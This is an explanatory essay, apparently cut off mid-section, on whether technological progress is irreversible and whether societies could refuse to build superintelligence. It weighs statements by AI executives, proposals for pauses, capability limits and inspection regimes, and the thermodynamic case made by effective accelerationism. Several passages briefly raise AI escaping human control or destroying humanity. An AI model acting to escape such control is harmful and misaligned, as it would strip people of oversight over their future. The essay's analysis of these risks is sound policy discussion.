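# Is technological progress irreversible, and could a society refuse to build superintelligence?

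## What it means to call progress irreversible or superintelligence inevitable

Technological progress is the growth of what people can do with tools, machines and methods. Whether anyone can halt that growth, or steer it away from one invention, is a general question that now applies to superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every kind of intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their critics want governments to forbid it. A common reply, often from the people building it, is that a ban would be pointless because superintelligence is coming anyway.

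In 2019, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, compared his company's ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. He paraphrased the project's leader, Robert Oppenheimer, who thought scientific progress was bound to produce the atomic bomb. "Technology happens because it is possible," Altman said, according to a New York Times profile by Cade Metz, republished by the NZ Herald (2023). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, made a similar claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor".

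Altman's sentence can't be right if taken literally, because engineers know how to build many things that no one has ever paid them to build. "Because it is possible" has to be shorthand for a longer claim about money, rivalry, curiosity and the number of people able to do the work, and that is the claim worth testing.

### The terms

The definition of superintelligence above is close to the one commonly used since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 work on the subject. The words "virtually all" in *hyper intelligence*, a reference entry from the engineers' association IEEE, distinguish such a system from one that beats people only at a limited set of tasks, so a program that can defeat every living chess player does not qualify.

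Artificial general intelligence (AGI) also falls short of superintelligence under most definitions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists several definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets a higher bar in Keep the Future Human. He defines "full" AGI as matching top human experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, and reserves "superintelligence" for systems that exceed that level. So a person can expect AGI within a few years and still think superintelligence is avoidable. The definition of superintelligence doesn't specify how much "greatly" means, which matters for predicting when it might arrive.

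Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it more than it steers it. Most academic specialists reject this in favor of what the historian G. Pascal Zachary calls "social shaping", the view that people and institutions make technologies what they are. His article in Technology and Society, *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), finds that almost no influential figure in American public life talks about AI that way. Its main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who treats AI as an outside force, then proposes a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the rich to cope with it. He takes AI's arrival as given but thinks society can choose how to respond. This combination is common. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a recent passage in which Amodei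 shifts the question from "whether to build AI" towards how to build it.

The scholars' consensus doesn't establish that people can refuse a technology altogether. Human decisions shaped the bicycle, for example, but that doesn't show that anyone could have decided against bicycles. Zachary repeats a complaint the political theorist Langdon Winner made about 25 years ago, that ideas like "contingency" work well for reconstructing past choices but don't help people with the choices they still face.

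Restraint is an actor's decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that it could have pursued and expected to gain from. A country that doesn't build superintelligence because it has no advanced chips is not exercising restraint, and neither is a company that drops a product nobody wanted.

### Four claims in one

Someone who says that progress can't be stopped may mean any of these:

- **Irreversible.** Once a society has a capability, it will not lose it or give it up.
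- **Inevitable.** People will develop the capability, whatever they choose.
- **Directional.** Over the long run technology changes mostly one way, towards more power, more complexity or whatever else the speaker is measuring.
- **Good.** That way is a good way to go.

Picture an island that lives by fishing, and a new net with a finer mesh. Suppose a shipwrecked sailor happens to show the islanders how to knot it. Nobody had to wash ashore, so the net was not inevitable, and it is the only change to their nets in five hundred years, so there is no trend. It also empties the bay. But every child can now make one, and the skill will never go away. Now suppose instead that anyone who knots nets is bound to hit on the finer mesh sooner or later, but that it needs fibre from a shrub, the shrub dies out, and two generations on the islanders are back with their old nets and a ruined bay. That net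 was inevitable and nothing else. Or the mesh gets a little finer each decade, to everyone's eventual cost, though the islanders could stop at any point and could burn the new nets and go back: a direction, and only that. Last, the finer net might feed the island well and still be something the islanders stumble on, use for one season and forget. (Strictly, "the direction is good" needs a direction to be about. What can stand alone is the judgement that a step that way would be an improvement.)

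People who defend building superintelligence often mix the claim that it would be good with the claim that it is inevitable. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, gives two reasons for working on it. The first is that it would lead to a much better world. The second is that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", since the gains are enormous, the cost falls every year, more and more actors are building it, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". The second reason is about inevitability, though its last clause also makes a claim about direction. The two reasons need separate support, because the difficulty of stopping superintelligence doesn't show that it would improve the world. If it wouldn't, that difficulty makes the situation worse.

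Amodei made the same two claims in November 2026, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in an essay that the Associated Press covered in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that no one could build AI safely. That belief would change his view that stopping is undesirable, but not his claim that stopping is infeasible for the world as a whole.

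Irreversibility is the easiest of the four to mistake for a prediction. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who argues in Obsolete that AGI is not inevitable, quotes the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technological growth: "The ratchet of progress only ever turns in one direction." A ratchet prevents backward movement, but someone still has to turn it forward. Progress could likewise be irreversible and still stop. No one has yet built a superintelligence, so there is none to give up, and if building one would be irreversible, that is a reason to take more care beforehand.

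What would count as evidence differs from claim to claim.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Techniques that survive wars, collapses and bans, or that people soon recover after losing them | A working technique that a society later could not carry out, or gave up for good |
| Inevitable by a given date | Inventors reaching the same result independently at about the same time; serious attempts at prevention that failed | A feasible, affordable and wanted technology that nobody had built by that date |
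| Directional | A measure, picked in advance, that rises across many societies and long periods | Long reversals, or equally reasonable measures that move opposite ways |
| Good | Better lives, by a standard the speaker has stated | Worse lives by that same standard, however much capability has grown |

Technological progress can be reversed when a society forgets how to do something, or when it still knows how but chooses not to. On whether the technology is good, three OpenAI founders pointed in 2023 to early benefits in education, creative work and personal productivity. Those benefits are real evidence about the chatbots of 2023 but weak evidence about superintelligence, which the founders expected to be more powerful than any technology people had yet dealt with.

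### Inevitable by when?

*On Inevitability*, by the programmer and essayist Fernando Borretti (31 August 2026), argues that "inevitable" with no date attached covers the entire future, over which almost anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable in that sense, if only because of thermodynamics. The mistake is to establish that something will happen eventually and then use that to draw conclusions about the near future. A person who will die someday has no reason to die today. Similarly, perhaps humans will not be the dominant intelligence in the universe a million years from now, but it does not follow that anyone should build their successor this decade.

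Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligence. The chance that it exists after n years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 per cent after ten years, 63 per cent after a hundred and more than 99.99 per cent after a thousand. Someone thinking of the next millennium could therefore call superintelligence practically inevitable, and someone thinking of the next decade could say it probably won't happen, without the two disagreeing. The near-certainty over the long run depends on the yearly chance not shrinking too much. If people drove it towards zero fast enough and kept it there, the total would never approach 100 per cent.

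Borretti makes claims of inevitability easier to check by replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Someone might hold that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. If superintelligence doesn't exist by 2036, a 2026 claim that it was 10-inevitable was false. The claim may have been false even if superintelligence does exist by then, because inevitability concerns what would have happened whatever people chose, and perhaps nobody with the power to stop it tried. Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can also help bring it about. A developer who is sure it is coming has a reason to build it first, and Borretti thinks many executives and national-security officials reason this way. The strongest evidence would come from seeing whether a serious attempt to prevent superintelligence succeeded.

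A forecast is a guess about what will happen given the choices people seem likely to make, so even a forecast with a date is not a claim of inevitability. For example, in 2023 the OpenAI founders thought it "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away. Amodei's remark about the transistor, which has no date, is a claim of inevitability.

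Borretti says superintelligence is not 10-inevitable, mainly because so few people could bring it about. By his count there are in effect two frontier companies, both in one city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars to move the frontier slightly. They draw on a small pool of researchers who keep changing employers. He counts only the United States and China as contenders. He thinks there was a much stronger case for predicting the spread of nuclear weapons when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them.

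This is a good argument that prevention is possible in the near term, but it is little help in judging whether anyone will attempt it. Counting only two companies also seems too simple. Amodei estimates that American developers are usually only a few months apart and that Chinese models are seldom more than six to twelve months behind them, so stopping only the leaders would probably delay development by a year at most. Borretti's view that these companies have little political power to resist regulation is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's complaint that, with trillions of dollars a year at stake, even the simplest restrictions struggle to pass.

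Borretti's and the OpenAI founders' claims about cost are probably compatible, though they appear to conflict. The cost of advancing the frontier can rise while the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls. If both trends hold, superintelligence could be quite stoppable over ten years, while only a handful of organisations can afford to attempt it, but much harder to stop over fifty.

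### What refusing would consist of

"Refusal", like "inevitable", can mean several things, and the mildest is delay. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and longer if its safety work had not gone well enough by then. A delay like this changes the timetable but not the aim, so it is compatible with the view that superintelligence is inevitable.

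A conditional prohibition forbids developing a technology until stated conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for one that stays in force until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. No one can know in advance how long such a ban would last. It would only be a delay if the conditions turned out to be easy to meet, but it could become permanent without anyone having chosen that if they proved impossible.

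In a related OpenAI proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, also of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is a considerable change from Altman's 2019 remark, and he seems to know it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which he calls it "not a natural position for me". Ana Maria Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

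Relinquishment, which goes furthest, means giving up a technology with no plan to return to it. The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed this for whole fields of technology 25 years ago. Amodei read Joy's essay at the time and admires it, but still thinks relinquishment is the wrong answer. Borretti concludes that people must prevent the construction of superintelligence and sets no conditions for lifting the ban, so his position also counts as relinquishment, though he would give up far less than Joy.

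Each of these forms must also specify who refuses, whether one company, one country or everyone. The claim that superintelligence is inevitable is about everyone. OpenAI could keep its promise never to build an uncontrollable system, and someone else could still build one. With most technologies, a society can refuse on its own behalf, as a country can by choosing not to have nuclear power stations. But if superintelligence is as powerful as both its builders and its opponents expect, a society that declined to build it may still have to live with the effects of others building it. Asking whether a society could refuse therefore means asking both whether it could decline to build superintelligence and whether it could escape the consequences if others built it.

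Amodei argues against refusal on the grounds that it would only be partial. If one company holds back, he argues, others will build superintelligence nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies holds back, authoritarian states will carry on. He sees no way to persuade those states to stop, and no meaningful way to enforce an agreement if they agreed. Borretti answers that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can the Chinese government, which doesn't want to be destroyed either. That answer depends on both governments believing in the catastrophe, and it doesn't address enforcement.

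In a 2023 essay, the OpenAI founders wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Yet earlier in the same essay, they proposed an international authority to inspect and restrict the largest AI projects, and said that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way" towards making it practical. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. An inspectorate that could enforce such a limit would already have most of what it needed to stop that growth entirely.

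## The comparison with entropy

Some people think physics makes technological progress unstoppable. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began in 2022, rests its case on thermodynamics. Its manifesto describes progress as a ratchet that turns only one way. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes two more of its claims, that the engine of technological capitalism "cannot be stopped" and that "going back is not an option". The movement's best-known figure is Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum-computing engineer at Google who founded an AI hardware company. He posted as Beff Jezos until Forbes revealed his identity in 2023. If Verdon is right about the physics, an agreement not to build superintelligence has almost no chance of holding.

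### The argument from physics

Verdon and a co-founder who writes as Bayeslord set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. An outside source of energy, such as the Sun, acts on matter. The matter rearranges itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns more of it into entropy. The name for this is dissipative adaptation, and the idea comes from the physicist Jeremy England.
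2. Futures in which matter has adapted like this are exponentially likelier than futures in which it hasn't.
3. Many copies use up free energy faster than one original, so matter that replicates is likelier still. Evolution is a special case of the principle.
4. Intelligence is a faster version of the same adaptation, because it lets a living thing spot patterns that lead to more resources.
5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism steers resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too.
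6. Higher intelligence gives a meta-organism an advantage, so higher forms of it, which need not be biological, will be "naturally statistically favored".

They conclude from this that people should help the process along and follow what they call the "will of the universe". They also expect consciousness to appear in any intelligence that grows large enough. They claim that clever machines with no inner life, which some people worry about, would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage to conscious ones, but they don't explain why.

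Equations support only the claims about matter, and the claims about minds and markets extend those equations by analogy.

### The second law is about odds

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's visible state. If a box holds 100 gas molecules, each equally likely to be in the left half or the right, exactly one arrangement puts all 100 on the left, while about 10²⁹ split them evenly. Molecules moving at random will almost always end up spread out, although no force pushes them that way and every collision could happen in reverse. The second law of thermodynamics is a law of probability, under which the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, can fall but almost never does.

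How irreversible behaviour comes out of reversible equations is the subject of a family of results that *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007) reviews. The chemist Gavin Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation for free energy differences*, a paper from 1999, starts from one that relates a process to the same process played backwards, like a film in reverse:

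P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

Q is the heat that the forward process releases into the surroundings, T is their temperature in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. kT is roughly the energy of a single molecule's random thermal motion. The relation holds for a system in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that their temperature stays fixed. The system's particles must move partly at random, each step must depend only on the current state, and every small step must be possible in both directions. The system can be very far from equilibrium. Crooks's example is a gas in a cylinder as a piston compresses it.

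At the scale of molecules, the odds against reversal are modest. A process that releases heat equal to kT is only 2.7 times more likely than its reverse, and one that releases 10 kT is about 22,000 times more likely. The odds are far greater for a 0.17 kg billiard ball that rolls at 2 metres per second on a table at 300 K until friction stops it. All of its kinetic energy, ½ × 0.17 × 2² or 0.34 joules, becomes heat. At 300 K, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the heat released is about 8 × 10¹⁹ kT. The odds against the table's atoms happening to push together and send the ball back are therefore about exp(8 × 10¹⁹) to one, a number that would take about eighty times the age of the universe to write out at one digit per second.

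Crooks's theorem implies that the second law holds on average. Let ω be the total entropy produced in one run of a process, measured in units of k. By the theorem, the average of exp(−ω) over many runs equals 1. Since exp(−ω) is never smaller than 1 − ω, the average of ω can't be negative. Entropy can still fall in a single run, and in small systems it often does.

(Verdon and Bayeslord cite all this as the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". That runs two names together. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is an older result about systems close to equilibrium, whereas *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) treats the relations of Crooks and the physicist Christopher Jarzynski as fluctuation theorems. Nothing in the argument hangs on the slip.)

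### England's four terms

Crooks's relation compares a process with its own reverse, but an argument about where the world is heading has to compare two different futures. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) makes that comparison. It considers a large collection of particles in contact with a heat bath, while an outside force that varies over time does work on the collection. An example would be a regularly shaken dish of bacteria in a warm water bath. The system starts in some visible state I, and the paper compares how likely it is to be in state II or state III after a fixed time.

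Dividing one Crooks-type relation by another gives the answer. The derivation needs some simplifications. The outside force has to act long enough for the system to forget the details of its starting arrangement, and the average covers only the routes that are reasonably likely, since freak routes would otherwise dominate it. The result is:

ln [P(I→II) / P(I→III)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III.

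- Ω counts the microscopic arrangements that fit the end state. All else equal, the more disordered state is likelier. In the version that Perunov, Marsland and England published in 2016, closeness to thermal equilibrium takes the place of this term.
- R is the chance that the system would return to its starting state in the same time if all motions and the outside force ran backwards. An end state with an easier way back is likelier, which sounds wrong until one remembers that a low barrier speeds up traffic in both directions. In effect R measures how easy the end state is to reach.
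- Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the end state, divided by kT. More heat makes the state likelier.
- Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from one route to another. More variation makes the state less likely.

So only Ψ is average dissipation. Its effect can be illustrated by a particle in the middle of three hollows in a row. With equal barriers on either side, the particle hops left as often as right. An outside force then makes the left-hand hollow and its barrier rise and fall together, so that the climb back out of that hollow is always the same height. The particle mostly crosses when the barrier is low, which is also when the left-hand hollow is deepest, and it gives off heat as it drops in. If the barriers were originally 10 kT high, leftward hops become about 150 times more likely than rightward ones when the left-hand barrier is lowest, and about 27 times more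 likely averaged over the whole cycle. The particle therefore drifts left, giving off heat as it does.

Φ can undo this. Suppose the routes to state II release 50 kT on average but vary so widely that Φ is 47, while the routes to state III release a steady 10 kT and Φ is 1. The net scores are 3 and 9, so state III is likelier by a factor of exp(6), or about 400, though reaching it releases only a fifth as much heat. Perunov and colleagues state that maximising Ψ alone "is not predicted to correspond to a likely outcome". Much of the heat in a driven system comes from particles going round in circles, which doesn't move the system to a new state.

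So the second step of the e/acc argument drops most of the equation. England and his co-workers describe a tendency that operates when the other terms are equal, while the founders of e/acc claim that the universe "exponentially favors" whatever converts the most free energy. A subtler difference is that Ψ measures the heat released while a state forms, not how fast the state burns energy afterwards. Perunov and colleagues think that a structure with such a history will tend to look well tuned to its energy source, but they offer this as a plausibility argument and have not proved it for matter in general.

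There is some evidence for the tendency. Perunov and colleagues mention an experiment in which silver nanorods, assembling under coloured light, came to resonate at the frequency of that light. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) cites simulations from 2017 in which driven systems organised themselves according to their history of dissipation. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* presented the early tests as showing how order can arise from nothing. But these systems are small, and what emerges in them is far simpler than a bacterium. The physicist Sara Walker, quoted in *the physics of lifes origins* (2017), called England's thesis "necessary but not sufficient" to explain life, because living things take in information about their surroundings and respond to it. Her example is Jupiter's Great Red Spot, which has been dissipating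 energy for at least 300 years without doing this. The example is especially awkward for e/acc, whose argument depends on dissipation leading to intelligence.

England himself has encouraged bold readings of his idea. In *Fuel Cuts, Part 2*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's environmental-humanities programme (PPEH), he says life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling down a hill", but he also makes clear that his idea doesn't replace natural selection. Not every supporter of e/acc relies on his idea. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) supports aligning with the will of the universe but suggests that explaining life will probably require new physics.

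### Applying the equation

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's derivation and asks whether anyone could use it to predict something they didn't already know. To answer this, the essay draws a boundary around a system and estimates the four terms.

The first system is a tree and its soil, behind a barrier that only radiation can cross, so sunlight comes in and heat goes out. The leaves catch some of the light, and the tree eventually burns the sugar it makes and gives off that energy as heat. Without the tree, the light would warm the soil directly and the total heat would be about the same, so Ψ doesn't favour the tree. The first term counts against it, because dead matter is closer to equilibrium, which is why a tree rots once nothing repairs it. If the system starts as a seed, the reversal term also counts against the tree,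 since a tree turning back into a seed is a more elaborate process than rot undoing itself. These estimates suggest that the system should end up as dead matter, and in the long run it does. But seeds do sprout, and an enclosed tree might live for a century first, so estimates this rough can't be used to predict what happens before then.

A tree with no room for offspring may be an unfair test, so the next system is the whole Earth. Light arrives from a solar surface at about 6,000 K, and the planet radiates the energy back into space as heat at about 288 K, whether the light passes through a forest, a wheat field and a factory or just hits bare rock. The essay leaves out reflection. Light that bounces off snow or sand never becomes heat, and plants change how much of it bounces, so life does alter the total somewhat. But this effect is much smaller than one would expect if life existed because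 it dissipates more.

Mercury receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth, but its radius is only 0.38 times as large. In total it takes in between two-thirds and one and a half times as much sunlight as the Earth and turns it into heat, yet it has no life. The amount of energy a planet dissipates therefore doesn't show whether it has life. This doesn't refute England, because his equation compares two outcomes for one system, not two planets. What Mercury lacks is in its chemistry, which enters the equation through the terms for equilibrium and reversal. Nobody can calculate those terms for a planet without first doing all the chemistry and biology that looking only at dissipation was supposed to avoid.

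The universe as a whole, which is the case the founders of e/acc need, doesn't meet the equation's conditions because, as far as anyone knows, nothing outside it does work on it. Ordinary thermodynamics applies instead, and the universe uses up its free energy and gets colder. Life isn't the largest source of entropy either. In a 2010 tally by the astronomers Lineweaver and Egan, which the essay uses, the boundary of the observable universe comes first and black holes next, and ordinary stars are 44 orders of magnitude below the top. Throwing a given mass of nutrients into a black hole would produce far more entropy than growing bacteria on it.

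The argument that life must win eventually also has a problem with time. If a planet can fall into a dead state in one large irreversible step, its odds of recovering are like those for the billiard ball, and a steady advantage for living states would take too long to have a noticeable effect.

### From matter to technology

The argument might work better for societies than for planets. In *Dissipate to replicate*, a short piece in Nature Physics, Buchanan (2015) points out that societies have used more energy overall as they grew more sophisticated, even while they became more efficient. He thinks this fits England's picture "at least crudely", but leaves open whether it follows from a general principle.

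The second law of thermodynamics alone can't settle whether technological progress is irreversible. As the biologist Gunther Stent pointed out in a discussion printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the law concerns isolated systems, and people and their societies are not isolated. An open system can become more or less ordered as long as the total entropy of the system and its surroundings increases, so a growing city and an abandoned one are both consistent with the law.

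The law also doesn't determine how fast a change happens. At room temperature and pressure, diamond is less stable than graphite, but it doesn't noticeably turn into graphite because the energy barrier between the two forms is so high. England's equation accounts for barriers in its reversal term, but no one knows how to calculate that term for an economy. The comparison with entropy therefore doesn't support a claim that superintelligence is inevitable within ten years. An estimate of the rate would have to come from facts about chips, money and researchers.

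Even if physics did push societies to dissipate as much energy as possible, it wouldn't push them towards AI in particular. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of electricity gives off a gigawatt of heat, the same as a field of electric heaters drawing a gigawatt. By that measure, more efficient chips even count against a data centre, because each calculation releases less heat.

Most of the heat the Earth gives off does not come from civilisation. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, roughly one part in 6,000 of the sunlight the planet absorbs. Solar panels and windmills only divert energy that would have become heat anyway. Fossil fuels and uranium fit e/acc better, since using them releases heat that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. But coal is stored sunlight, so burning it largely releases heat that would have been given off long ago if plants had not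 captured the energy. Nobody split uranium on purpose before the twentieth century, so if dissipation explains intelligence, it has to explain the long period before reactors too.

The comparison with entropy also applies to the loss of technology. Machines rust, and skills fade unless someone practises and teaches them. Keeping a chip factory running takes constant work, largely to undo the disorder that the second law leads us to expect. When a library burns down, the fire releases far more heat than the billiard ball did, and the odds against the smoke turning back into books are correspondingly worse. Losing knowledge this way is about as irreversible, in the physicist's sense, as anything can be. The ratchet in the e/acc manifesto depends on a different kind of irreversibility, in which societies keep what they have learned. If they do, it is because people copy, repair and teach.

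### From "is" to "ought"

Even a proven tendency wouldn't show that anyone should help it along. Samuel Hammond makes this objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), though he declares a philosophical affinity for e/acc. He shares its interest in how statistical physics underlies self-organising systems, and takes the risk of AI destroying humanity seriously partly for that reason. But he rejects the idea that one can "extract an ought from this is". He argues that free energy makes useful work possible, but what counts as useful depends on who is asking. He suggests that AIs might one day rearrange every atom in the solar system into one intricate crystal, an extremely improbable state of matter, and asks what it would be for.

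Verdon and Bayeslord could answer that they value the growth of intelligence and civilisation, and that thermodynamics happens to favour it. That position is coherent, but it rests on their values, which need their own defence. The LessWrong essay draws a comparison with infant death, which nature also seemed to favour for most of history and which people fought anyway.

The same essay points out that it is odd to urge people to follow a law of physics, since someone who falls out of an aeroplane doesn't get to choose whether to obey gravity. In the e/acc notes, the founders ask readers to acknowledge the adaptive principle and to help accelerate it "rather than attempt to decelerate it". Asking this is pointless unless readers could decelerate it, in which case physics hasn't settled the matter. The founders can reply that people affect the speed and not the destination, but then they again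 need a rate, and most of the disagreement about the next few decades is over speed.

Hammond thinks civilisation may well be heading into a new phase whether or not people want it to, much as water freezes when the temperature drops. He adds that physics doesn't determine which of many possible arrangements it settles into, and that some would be much better for people than others. On that view, people acting together could still influence the outcome. His freezing analogy doesn't settle whether never building superintelligence is one of the possible outcomes.

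### What is left of the argument

One version of the e/acc claim survives these objections. When systems compete for the same resources, those that capture and use more energy will tend to grow at the expense of the others. This is a claim about selection among competitors, and its plausibility doesn't depend on Crooks's work.

Physics gives the comparison some support. England has shown that anything that copies itself must release, on average, a minimum amount of heat each time. Perunov and colleagues conclude that their account of adaptation becomes the same as Darwin's when a system consists of self-replicators. In their example, two nearly identical microbes share a flask, and the descendants of the one with a slightly quicker enzyme take over. But they also point out that it makes no sense to ask whether blue whales are fitter than phytoplankton, which live in the same ocean and depend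 on each other. Capturing more energy wins in the flask because the microbes need the same food and neither can leave or make an agreement with the other.

Very little of the e/acc case against regulation is about heat. Verdon and Bayeslord cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. They argue that regulators suppress variation and use models far too simple for the economy they are trying to steer. This is a respectable argument for letting many firms try many things. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means success at leaving descendants, which isn't the same as being good for anybody, and a society that ruled out one kind of machine would still have plenty of variation in everything else.

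The argument therefore depends on rivalry. If there were no competitors, or if they agreed on a limit and kept to it, no law of thermodynamics would prevent a society from refusing to build superintelligence. We can only find out how closely companies and governments resemble microbes in a flask by studying companies and governments.

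## Why technologies are seldom lost, and how some were

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, thinks people are very good at keeping what they have learned. In *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he writes that societies have almost never given up a working technology without replacing it with something better. Farming peoples rarely go back to hunting, and money rarely disappears once it is common. Even outdated tools stay in use. Blacksmiths still make swords for ceremonies, and people buy more bicycles than cars each year. Kelly discusses only four exceptions, including Japan's long retreat from firearms.

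Kelly goes further in *Technologies Don't Go Extinct*, where he claims that no invention has ever vanished from the whole world. The journalist Robert Krulwich looked for counterexamples. He tried carbon paper, parts for steam-powered cars and Paleolithic hammers, and found that people still make all of them. But this stronger claim rules out little, as the hammers show. Industrial societies had long forgotten how to chip flint when archaeologists taught themselves to do it again, so a society can lack a technique for centuries without contradicting Kelly's claim. Whether a society could lose AI, or give it up, depends on his more modest claim.

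Kelly gives four reasons why technologies are seldom lost. The first is momentum. American engineers had settled the voltages and frequencies of the country's electricity supply by 1900, and they haven't changed since because too much equipment depends on them. The second is that technologies create needs. A mobile phone needs a charger, then voicemail, then apps, and before long hundreds of other products rely on it. Both are reasons people choose to keep a technology, and they grow stronger as more people use it. They apply to the AI that businesses already depend on, but not yet to superintelligence.

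Kelly's third reason is that engineers design machines to run by themselves. This seems beside the point, because a rice cooker that switches itself on can't build another one, and it would disappear like any other appliance if factories stopped making it.

Kelly considers the fourth reason, self-organisation, the most important. When enough parts interact, stable arrangements appear that nobody planned, and these become the parts of the next arrangement. He ties this to a cosmic tendency towards order, a claim that has much the same problems as the argument from thermodynamics. But the idea that people build new things out of stable units has a good explanation that doesn't depend on any cosmic tendency.

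### The two watchmakers

The explanation comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), in which the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit and ten of the larger units into a watch. Each watch takes him 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small jobs, and when he answers the phone he loses only his work on the current one.

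Let the chance of an interruption be 0.01 for each part added. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or by Simon's figure 44 in a million. Hora finishes any one job with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, about nine in ten. Simon then multiplies three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 jobs for every one that Tempus completes.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five, which is 20 times as much.
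- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed job.

Tempus takes (1/111) × 20 × 20,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch, a figure Simon gives as about 4,000, and Tempus goes out of business.

The true figure is about half that. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's article, a set of notes for computer science students at MIT, works it out properly. If T = 1/(1 − p) is the average number of tries needed to add one part, a job of k parts takes T + T² + … + Tᵏ steps on average. That comes to 2,316,257 steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, a ratio of 1,973. Simon had in effect charged Hora five parts' work per attempt, although nine in ten of his attempts succeed and use all ten parts. The lesson survives the correction. (Kelly retells the story with a one-in-ten chance of interruption, at which Tempus would finish fewer than one watch in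 10⁴⁵ attempts.)

Technology is full of units like Hora's. Engineers combined vacuum tubes and capacitors into amplifiers, then amplifiers and other components into radios, and someone whose radio project fails still has the amplifier. The Technium also describes a simulation by the economist Brian Arthur, in which a computer combined simple logic circuits at random and eventually produced one that could add eight-bit numbers. The odds of assembling that circuit in a single random try were about one in 10 to the power 177,554. The simulation succeeded by keeping and reusing smaller working circuits, such as a two-bit adder.

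But the parable leaves out upkeep. Hora's finished units sit on a shelf until he wants them, which is a fair assumption for brass gears over an afternoon. A skill, though, lasts only as long as somebody can do it and somebody else is learning it, so a society can lose its stable units even if no one ever interrupts the work.

### How an island might lose its tools

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas later cut the island off. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the Tasmanians lost a series of useful technologies over the roughly 8,000 years before Europeans arrived. These probably included bone tools, warm clothing, nets, fishing spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs. He explains the loss with a model in which a skill can decline even when everyone is trying to learn it.

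In each generation, everyone copies the most skilled person on the island. Most learners fall short, typically by an amount a, which is larger for harder skills. Their results also vary, by an amount that b measures, so now and then a learner turns out better than the teacher. If N people learn from one another, the average skill changes each generation by

−a + b(e + ln N)

Here e is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The formula adds two gaps. The first, between the average learner and the person copied, is −a + be, because Henrich assumes that learners' results follow a lopsided bell curve (a Gumbel distribution). The second, between that person, the best of N, and the rest of the previous generation, averages b ln N. A larger population helps because its best member is likely to be further ahead of the rest.

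Setting the change to zero gives the population at which the skill just holds steady:

N* = exp(a/b − e)

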